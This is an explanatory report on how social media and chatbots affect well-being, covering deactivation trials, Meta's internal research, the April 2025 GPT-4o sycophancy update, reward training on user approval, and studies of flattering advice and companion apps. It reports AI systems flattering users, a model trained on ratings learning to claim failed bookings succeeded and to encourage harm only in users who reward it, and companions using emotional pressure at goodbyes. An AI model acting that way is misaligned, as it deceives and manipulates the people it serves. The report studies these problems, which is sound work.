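The largest experiment took place before the 2020 US election, as part of a collaboration between Meta and outside academics. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults. They paid a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Because both groups were paid to quit, everyone knew the study was about quitting, which reduced the risk that one group would report feeling better just because it expected to. Participants said before and after how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

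Six weeks without Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance after they corrected for testing many outcomes.

An improvement of 0.060 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to ahead of 52.4% of it. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the effect was as if about 4 people in 100 had said they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes" and nobody else had changed their answer. The average psychological treatment, such as a course of mindfulness, improves well-being by 0.27 standard deviations, more than four times as much as quitting Facebook did.

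Women aged 18 to 24 gained more from leaving Instagram, 0.111 standard deviations, while no other group showed a clear effect. This fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the differences between groups could still be due to chance. Participants who left Instagram moved all the time they saved to other apps, so the experiment compared Instagram with a mixture of TikTok, YouTube and other apps, and would not detect any harm that Instagram shares with them.

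Smaller trials tend to find larger effects. A meta-analysis of 32 of them, with 5,544 participants, found that cutting back reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations. Christopher Ferguson, the psychologist quoted above, had earlier pooled 27 studies and found an average benefit of 0.088, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Other researchers reanalyzed Ferguson's data and found that people felt worse in trials shorter than a week and better, by 0.156, in longer ones. Haidt and Rausch think the short trials captured something like withdrawal. That is plausible, but the pattern comes from splitting data that Ferguson had already published, so it needs confirming with new data. Allcott and colleagues' trial lasted much longer than a week and found less than half the 0.156 benefit.

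A modest average effect can matter for people near a clinical threshold. Haidt and Rausch take a well-being scale with a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. About 7.7% of people would score below 41. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, the average gain in well-being in the 32 trials, that share would fall to 5.0%, a reduction of about a third. If scores rose by 0.060 standard deviations, as in the Facebook experiment, it would fall to 6.8%, a reduction of about a ninth. Both calculations assume that depressed people gain as much as everyone else and that results from paid volunteers apply to the whole population.

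In the newest trials, most people did not cut back as much as they were asked to. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments at Carleton University in Canada with more than 870 young adults. Telling participants to limit themselves to 30 or 60 minutes a day did not improve their mental health, but most of them exceeded the limit. In the first three experiments, people who normally spent almost three hours a day on social media cut their use by only 12 to 29 minutes. These results are good reason to doubt that advising people to cut back helps, but they show little about what would happen to someone who followed the advice.

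The benefit of using less social media may be greater for people who are already struggling. In a trial that Haidt and Rausch cite, 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25 carried on as usual or cut down to an hour a day for three weeks. Those who cut down became less depressed and anxious and slept better. *Less social media usage is associated with improved internalizing symptoms* (Xiao, 2026) reports a similar pattern among young adults who used social media heavily and already had symptoms. Allcott and colleagues, however, found no significant difference in benefit between participants whose mood was better at the start and those whose mood was worse.

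None of these trials isolates the ranking. Someone who quits Instagram gives up friends' photographs, strangers' videos, advertisements and private messages all at once.

### What Meta's own research found

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported on internal research by Instagram's owner, Facebook (now Meta). Frances Haugen, a former employee, had leaked the research. According to the most widely quoted slide, from 2019, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

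Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Facebook's head of research at the time, pointed out that body image was the only one of 12 issues on which more of the affected girls said "worse" than "better". These are four of the issues:

| Issue in the past month | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
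|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | about 32% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |

The sample was also small. According to Facebook's notes in *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, fewer than 150 teenage girls across six countries answered the question about body image, so at most about 49 said "worse" and 33 said "better". The company did not choose them at random, and even if it had, the true share answering "worse" could easily have been anywhere from 25% to 40%.

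The complaint about wording is only partly fair. The Journal had said the slide was about girls who experience these issues, and Fox Business' *Instagram acknowledges app can harm teens' self-esteem in response to report* included the same qualification. But Michigan Public (2021) noted that the finding was widely reported as if it applied to all teenage girls. The company's strongest objection is that the survey asked users to judge how Instagram had affected them, which they may not know. That objection applies equally to the 11 issues on which Instagram did well.

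Other internal surveys were far larger. Haidt and Rausch cite one of 50,590 Instagram users in ten countries, in which 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26% of all users. In another, by Arturo Béjar, an employee who later became a whistleblower, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the past week. Béjar's survey is stronger evidence than the famous slide, because teenagers can report an unwanted advance without having to judge what affects their mental health.

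Meta also ran an experiment, Project Mercury, which court filings by American school districts revealed in November 2025. In the 2020 study, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen had people stop using Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted by Carrier Management (2025). According to the filings, Meta then called off further work and internally dismissed the results as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee reportedly compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. Meta says it stopped the study because the methods were flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*.

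### Why a damning document can be weak science

A company's conduct has to be judged by what its managers believed and what they did about it. If their own researchers warned them of harm and they ended the research, that is troubling even if the warning later proves mistaken. Reuters' *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* reports that the filing also accuses Meta of telling Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. A one-week study of Facebook users would not have supplied that number, but a candid answer would still have mentioned the study.

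The quoted summary of Project Mercury does not include the number of participants, the size of the effects or the number of people who dropped out. Without these figures, readers cannot judge whether Facebook causes depression. Participants also knew they had quit, so they may have reported the improvement they expected. The company chose not to publish the study, and the plaintiffs' lawyers selected the passages that were quoted.

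The published experiment by Allcott and colleagues, from the same year, is a useful check because outside academics led it. Quitting Facebook also improved people's mood in that experiment, which makes Meta's dismissal of Project Mercury less convincing. But the improvement was small, and Meta's part in the experiment shows that the company did not abandon all such research. Juries decide a narrower question than scientists do. In March 2026, a California jury had to consider whether compulsive use was a substantial factor in one woman's problems, as Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) explains.

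### Why years of use did not settle the question

The best time to measure what social media does to teenagers was before most of them had it. A company could have opened its service to randomly chosen schools first and compared their pupils with pupils at schools still waiting for it, but none did. The college study comes closest, though it relied on a rollout that wasn't designed as an experiment and a health survey that happened to be running at the time. It was published 16 years after the rollout ended.

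By the time researchers began running large trials, almost everyone had a social media account, so the researchers could only pay volunteers to leave for a few weeks while the volunteers' friends stayed. Such a trial cannot show how growing up on Instagram from the age of 11 affects a girl. Social media companies were running A/B tests constantly, but mainly to increase use.

Chatbots are past their earliest stage, but their makers can still randomize the release of new features. A company introducing a longer memory or a more affectionate voice could offer it first to a random half of consenting adults, then track sleep, loneliness and depression in both halves for a year. To measure effects on friendships and classrooms, it could release the feature town by town in random order. Teenagers would need their parents' consent and closer supervision, but leaving them out would repeat the largest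 gap in the social media experiments.

The researchers would also have to say beforehand which outcomes they cared about and how large an effect would worry them. Both sides cited Hancock's and Ferguson's reviews as evidence because other people could divide up the results afterward. Researchers have begun randomized trials with chatbot users, but a trial of a few weeks has the same limitation as the study in which people spent six weeks without Instagram.

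## How user approval and return visits shape a chatbot

Liking a post can change what a user's feed shows the next time it loads, but giving a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up doesn't immediately change the model. The company may later use that rating, along with many others, to train a new version for all users. Chatbots therefore adapt to users' tastes more slowly and less individually than feeds do, though the difference is shrinking.

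### How quickly each system adapts

X's ranking network uses a user's recent activity, so a new like can affect the next batch of posts without retraining. Companies can also retrain such a network on new clicks within hours.

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in the model's first year, or about one every ten weeks. Meta has updated its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger more often. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes eight new versions between August 2024 and April 2025, almost one a month. Between releases, a chatbot adapts to an individual only through the conversation, stored memories and settings such as a chosen personality.

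Feeds also have more data to learn from than chatbots do. The software can record at least how long a user looked at each post, whereas few people rate a chatbot's answers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that users of Meta's AI assistant gave a "love" reaction, a heart, to only about 0.1% of its messages. With Meta's traffic, that was still enough to collect 100,000 examples.

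### Where engagement can enter

Users' behavior can shape a chatbot at several points, and the effects differ in speed and reach.

| Point of entry | What the company does | Who is affected, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Trains the model to earn better ratings | Everyone, at the next release |
| Choice of version | Releases the candidate that does best in an A/B test | Everyone, at the next release |
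| System prompt | Edits the standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation | Everyone, within hours |
| Memory and settings | Adds notes about the user to what the model reads | One user, from the next message |
| Choice of reply | Has the model write several replies and shows the one that scores highest | One user, at every message |

Choosing among several replies is the closest to what a feed does. Choosing among versions can favor engagement even if no reward signal measures it, which makes it easy to overlook. Suppose engineers train eight candidates purely for correctness and safety, but the candidates happen to differ a little in how much they flatter users. If flattery brings people back and the company releases the version with the highest return rate, it will tend to release one of the more flattering ones. If it builds the next eight candidates on that version,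 the effect can accumulate.

A company can raise engagement by changing only the rules around the model. Gorgias, which runs shopping assistants for online stores, changed how its assistant decides whether to ask a shopper another question or recommend a product. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (Jarboui and Memari, 2025) reports that conversations became longer in an A/B test, with no statistically significant increase in purchases. The change counted as a success because the goal was longer conversations.

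### When approval outweighs quality

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a wedding speech that runs to twenty minutes. A candid reply recommends cutting half of it, and a flattering one calls it moving and suggests a better opening line. The scores are invented:

| Reply | Quality | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The candid reply leads by 0.2 on quality and trails by 0.4 on approval. As with the weak business plan earlier, the winner depends on the weights. The flattering reply wins once approval's weight exceeds half of quality's. With a weight of 1 for quality and 0.4 for approval, the candid reply wins by 1.00 to 0.96. If engineers then cut quality's weight to 0.7 to make room for other signals, the flattering reply wins by 0.78 to 0.76, even though approval's weight hasn't changed.

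A lead of 0.02 may seem too small to matter, but training can magnify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a model on people's preferences. The model learns to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each reply as follows:

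new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

Here β measures how hard the company pushes for reward. Suppose the model flattered 20% of the time before training, and flattering replies always score 0.02 more than candid ones. The trained model would flatter 40% of the time with a β of 50 and 93% of the time with a β of 200. The effect is smaller if the model hardly ever flattered before training, because training then has little flattery to amplify.

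Picking the best of several replies works in a similar way. If 20% of a model's replies are flattering and the scoring software always ranks those highest, the user will get a flattering reply 59% of the time when the software picks from four candidates and 97% of the time when it picks from sixteen.

The argument depends on people rating agreeable replies more highly, and the evidence for that is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta researchers, examined three public datasets in which people had compared chatbot replies. In Anthropic's dataset, paid crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on replies, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment,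 whose annotators came from five countries.

Much of this preference was reasonable, since a chatbot should agree with people who are right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters still favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while annotators for Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's voters are probably the most like ordinary users clicking thumbs-up, so thumbs data may be riskier than ratings from people a company has asked to judge carefully. The researchers conclude that people do not generally prefer flattery. According to Shapira and colleagues' analysis, though, even a modest preference can matter when a company optimizes hard.

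### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI rewarded user approval in training its April 2025 update, and chose among candidate versions partly by how often users came back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the daily or weekly return rate had by then become an important measure for ChatGPT's product team. Engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, kept the few that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. Staff came to call the winning version HH.

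HH combined several changes, including the thumbs signal, fresher data and better use of memory, that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. OpenAI later said that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not say what that signal was or how much weight it lost. The account resembles the second half of the wedding-speech example, in which flattery wins because quality counts for less.

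Before the release, HH also went through a "vibe check", OpenAI's term for having experienced staff chat with a new model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the model was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user with over-the-top language.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team never formally reported its concern. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The company had to weigh its staff's impressions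 against good test scores and satisfied users, and it chose to release HH.

The update reached users on April 24 and 25. Sam Altman announced that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Complaints began almost immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more serious case, in which a user claimed that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

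By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It edited the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery quickly, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The system prompt that launched with the update may also have contributed to the problem. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that it had unintended effects.

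After the rollback, the model was still somewhat sycophantic. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, although Altman had said that the last couple of updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. A chatbot update changes many abilities at once, unlike an edit to one of a feed's weights, so restoring an old version to remove an unwanted trait can also remove improvements.

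In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help only if the company measured satisfaction well. HH had also won on daily return visits, which sound like a longer-term measure than thumbs-up clicks. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the A/B tests look good. The second promise addresses the April decision more directly. As of July 2025, according to Georgetown Law, OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them.

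It is also uncertain how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it has not published a comparison of HH with an otherwise identical version trained without the signal. The evidence that user approval influenced the decision to release the update is stronger, because OpenAI acknowledges that it relied on users' positive reactions.

### Early experiments on retention and approval

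Chai, a companion app, had optimized for engagement more openly two years earlier. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a system much like a social media feed. A language model wrote four candidate replies to each message. A second, smaller model scored them, and the user saw the one with the highest score. The scoring model learned from users' behavior, such as whether they kept chatting after a reply or pressed a button to get a different one.

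In A/B tests, this lengthened conversations by up to 70%. The researchers also followed new users for thirty days to compare three versions of the scoring model, with these gains over a chatbot that had none:

| What the scoring model predicted | Increase in conversation length | Increase in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | 3.6% | 24.7% |
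| Both | 16.8% | 30.3% |

Avoiding replies that people rejected improved retention twice as much as encouraging them to keep talking, though it barely lengthened conversations. This somewhat supports the argument that people come back to a chatbot because it served them well. But Chai's users came for entertainment and company, and the researchers did not measure whether the app was good for them. The paper was also unfinished, with placeholders for some results.

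In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how training on user approval changes a model. They started with a small Llama model that Meta had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave positive or negative ratings. The researchers repeatedly retrained the Llama model on these ratings, collecting new ones each round.

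Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the tool failed where the user couldn't see it. Admitting the failure got poor ratings, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of going. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

The researchers then set up the therapy scenario so that only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and give them that encouragement, while advising everyone else appropriately. A single model can therefore treat users very differently. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity detected no change.

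Safeguards helped only partly. Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it was up to three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better but sometimes backfired. In the booking scenario, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from traveling instead, which is harder to detect.

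The researchers simulated all the users and admit that some of the feedback was unrealistic. They showed that the training method can produce targeted manipulation if a few users reward it, but they did not measure how often real users reward it.

### Meta's experiments with live users

Han and colleagues trained a model to earn real people's approval. They first built software to predict whether a message would receive a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active again in the second week. They then trained three versions of Meta's assistant with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), varying only the weight on the predicted chance of a heart.

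| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase meant about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The strongest version gained these hearts but scored noticeably lower on helpfulness, as rated by a model trained on experts' judgments. Its safety score also fell. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship.

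People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages that said goodbye were twice as likely to receive one. The model therefore learned to say "bye" more often, sometimes in reply to a greeting. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that was not. Approval and time spent can therefore conflict. A chatbot trained on hearts may flatter users but also cut conversations short, which critics of endless scrolling would not expect.

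Nie and colleagues' stated goal was to increase engagement with Meta's AI characters, both how regularly people used them and how much they used them when they did. The main reward came from a model trained on human annotators' judgments of which reply was more engaging. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released increased use in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in regularity and 19.4% in amount of use.

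Version 12, the exception, shows what happens when a company pushes a reward too far. Its replies had a 70.7% win rate against the previous version's, as scored by the reward model, well above the usual 50% to 65%. People used the characters about as regularly as before, but the amount of use fell by 2.9%. The replies also contained too many emojis. The team then aimed to keep the win rate below 65%, and use rose again.

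The researchers also tried predicting whether users would continue a conversation or click thumbs-up. They decided against using these predictions as direct rewards, because people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. Training on those clicks would have reproduced the problem OpenAI had described. They used the predictions only to help choose example replies for the model to imitate, which limits the predictions' influence but does not remove it.

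Meta had learned from OpenAI's mistake, but its main safeguard protects engagement figures more than users. It caught version 12 because people used the characters less. HH had increased return visits, so it might well have passed a similar check. Meta's team also tracked safety violations, needless refusals, preachiness and other traits, but the report includes no measure of whether users were better off after months of chatting.

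### Whether chatbots are becoming more like feeds

Meta has a commercial reason to learn from users more quickly. People used a model that Nie and colleagues trained on recent conversations 10.6% more than one trained on conversations with older versions. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a continuous loop in which a company releases a model, collects its interactions, trains it on what the company learns from them and releases it again. This is faster than OpenAI's schedule in 2025 but slower than a feed that responds to the latest click, because each round has to finish before anyone gets a different model.

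Training can also make a shared chatbot better at adapting to individual users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used logged ChatGPT conversations to write a short summary of each user's preferences. The chatbot wrote 64 replies to a request, and a reward model that had read the user's summary picked the best and the worst. The researchers then trained the chatbot to favor the best. All users share the resulting chatbot, which has learned to adjust its replies to the summary it reads.

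A chatbot can learn from users without learning to flatter them. Jin and colleagues found that about a quarter of user messages asked the chatbot to try again and explained what was missing, while only 1.25% offered praise. Companies can learn what to fix from these corrections, but a heart shows only that the user was pleased. The researchers' other method trained the model on the corrections. In a version for math, simulated users pointed out where a solution had gone wrong, and average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

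Rewards based on one person's approval pose the greater danger. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes building a reward model for each user, warns that a model trained only on one person's past feedback could amplify extreme preferences. It would also have few examples to learn from, so the chatbot could more easily find shortcuts to a high score. If the man awake at midnight gave hearts to a few replies that criticized his friend, the chatbot might become more likely to write such replies.

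Continuous learning for each user is still mostly a proposal. *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (2026) treats it as future work and names forgetting as one obstacle, because new updates can erase behavior that is still useful. A chatbot can already choose among several candidate replies at every message, but Irvine and colleagues noted that doubling the number of candidates doubles the computation. A social media feed can score thousands of posts with little computation because people have already written them.

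Memory is the easier way to personalize a chatbot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to invite agreement with a user who was wrong or whose position was doubtful. Placing a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even if that person was not the user, while a long impersonal text lowered it slightly. The profiles were fictional, but the result supports the suspicion OpenAI voiced after the April update that memory can worsen sycophancy. OpenAI had seen this in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. The result is consistent with the four-week trial in which memory had little effect on attachment, since a chatbot can agree with people more without making them fonder of it.

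Chatbots are therefore becoming more like feeds, mainly because they have more information about each user, and less because they learn from each click. A company can get much of a feed's personalization by training one model to please many kinds of people and using memory to tell it which kind it is talking to. The published experiments do not show that OpenAI or its main rivals already do this with approval as the reward. If one did, Williams and colleagues' results suggest that a test with no user profile could miss the problem, because the model might flatter only the people who reward flattery.

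## What heavy and personal chatbot use does to people

Most of what researchers know about chatbots' effects on people comes from experiments lasting a month or less. People who choose to use a chatbot heavily tend to fare worse than others, but it is unclear whether the chatbot is the reason. There is better evidence that flattering replies affect people's judgment, at least right after a conversation.

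### The OpenAI and MIT studies

The best-known research is a pair of joint studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. One of them, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 4,076 users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with the chatbot aloud. Of these, 1,743 were heavy users, each among the thousand most active voice users on at least one day. The rest came from a random sample of voice users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did.

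The researchers also used software to look for emotional content, such as affection or requests for support, in the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users. Most of these users had most kinds of emotional content in fewer than 1% of their conversations. It was common only among the top tenth, and a few people had it in more than half of their conversations. Over about three months, emotional content mostly held steady or declined, though it increased for a small group. This counts against the idea that chatbots gradually draw most heavy users into an emotional relationship. But the survey was voluntary, and it did not track changes in well-being.

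The second study was a randomized trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed it, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned two things:

- **The version of ChatGPT:** text, a voice with a neutral personality or a voice with a more engaging one
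- **The type of conversation:** personal topics, such as a treasured memory, practical topics, such as budgeting, or anything the participant liked

*How AI and human behaviors shape psychosocial effects of chatbot use* measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. It first reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who had spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT. Its revised summary reports no significant effects of either the version of ChatGPT or the type of conversation.

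Comparing people who spent equal time with a chatbot can mislead if the chatbot's version affects how long they use it. Suppose lonely people chat for ten minutes a day with any version, while everyone else chats for five minutes by text and ten by voice. Among the ten-minute users, all the text users would be lonely, but only some of the voice users would be. Voice would seem to protect people from loneliness even if it had no effect on loneliness. A similar bias is possible here, because the most common combination among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic.

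Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the required five minutes. In the finding that drew most attention, those who used it more were lonelier at the end, socialized less and showed more dependence and problematic use. The heaviest users' contact with other people had also fallen since the start, so they had not just been less sociable all along. But something else could have caused both the heavier use and the decline, such as a partner moving out in the second week. To find out whether heavy use causes the decline, researchers would have to assign some people to use the chatbot more.

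On average, participants became less lonely over the four weeks but also socialized less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group to show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that people who used the engaging voice did no worse than those given the neutral voice or text, which is mildly reassuring. However, with about 327 people using each version, a simple comparison of two versions would usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's answers at the start would make the trial more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect an effect as small as the 0.06 standard deviations found when people quit Facebook.

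### Flattering advice

The effect of a chatbot's reply on one decision is easier to measure than the effect of a month of replies on someone's mood. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with people who had answered similar requests for advice. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 disputes in which Reddit users had judged that person to be in the wrong.

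The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these Reddit disputes and read a reply that either took their side or criticized them. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical version of GPT-4o. The table gives the difference the supportive replies made, in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

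| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends | Wish to use the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read supportive ones. A friendly tone made no difference to people's judgments. People trusted a reply less when it was labeled as AI-written, but the reply influenced them just as much, so a warning label would probably not help.

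The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral adviser. For the live chat, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, according to a preprint of the study. The one-point gap is therefore between people who talked to a supportive chatbot and people who talked to a critical one, and some of it may come from the critical one making people doubt themselves. The researchers had considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

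The researchers chose real conflicts that were ambiguous, and no one established who was at fault in them. Some participants who became less willing to apologize may have had nothing to apologize for. The imagined disputes are better evidence that flattery makes judgment worse, because other people had already judged who was at fault, while the live chat is better evidence that flattery affects how people see their own lives. All three experiments measured intentions within minutes, and participants who felt vindicated may still have apologized later.

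Friends could also correct a chatbot's bad advice, unless the chatbot makes people less inclined to listen to them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tested this in five studies with 3,075 people, including one study that lasted three weeks. Flattering replies consistently made people feel good at the time, but not more connected to the people in their lives or more open to being wrong. The researchers suggest that a chatbot's effortless understanding raises the standard people hold their friends to. If so, the man who couldn't sleep after his friend canceled might find it more effort to talk to that friend the next time they spoke.

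### Companion apps and goodbyes

Users of companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or characters, often say goodbye before they leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how the chatbots respond. They ran 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, with GPT-4o playing the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then saying goodbye. They judged whether each reply to the goodbye used emotional pressure to keep the user there.

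The share of replies that did so was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. It was zero on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The widely quoted average of 37% leaves out Flourish. The average across all six apps is 31%.

The researchers attribute the difference to whether an app's makers want to retain users or support their wellness. Flourish shows that a companion app can do without such replies, but the other five apps don't fully fit the explanation. Two years earlier, Chai had openly trained its system to keep people talking, yet it had the lowest rate of such replies among the five. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all showed ads, but their rates ranged from the highest to the lowest. The researchers also chose popular characters at random on several apps, and some of these characters may be clingy because users enjoy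 melodrama.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

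| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Objects that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

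All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer. Hints made people curious and the more forceful replies made them angry enough to write back, but the replies didn't work by making the chat more enjoyable. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, and one reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

The gains are large in relative terms but amount to less than a minute and a half. Participants also had no history with the companion, and the researchers had told them when to say goodbye. In three sets of ordinary or experimental conversations, only 12% to 23% included a farewell, though longer conversations were more likely to have one. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chatting and after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to depend on a long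 acquaintance. That doesn't show whether it still works the twentieth time, and the complaints about ChatGPT's teasers suggest that people get tired of it.

### Why some studies find benefits

Chatbots can also comfort people. *CoMPASS* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to users who depend on them, cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. In earlier work that included a week of daily 15-minute conversations, De Freitas and colleagues also found that AI companions can relieve loneliness, mainly by making people feel heard.

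But other studies find that users of AI companions are lonelier than average, partly because lonely people have more reason to seek one out. The short-term and long-term effects can also differ, because a conversation that relieves loneliness tonight may still take the place of a phone call to a friend.

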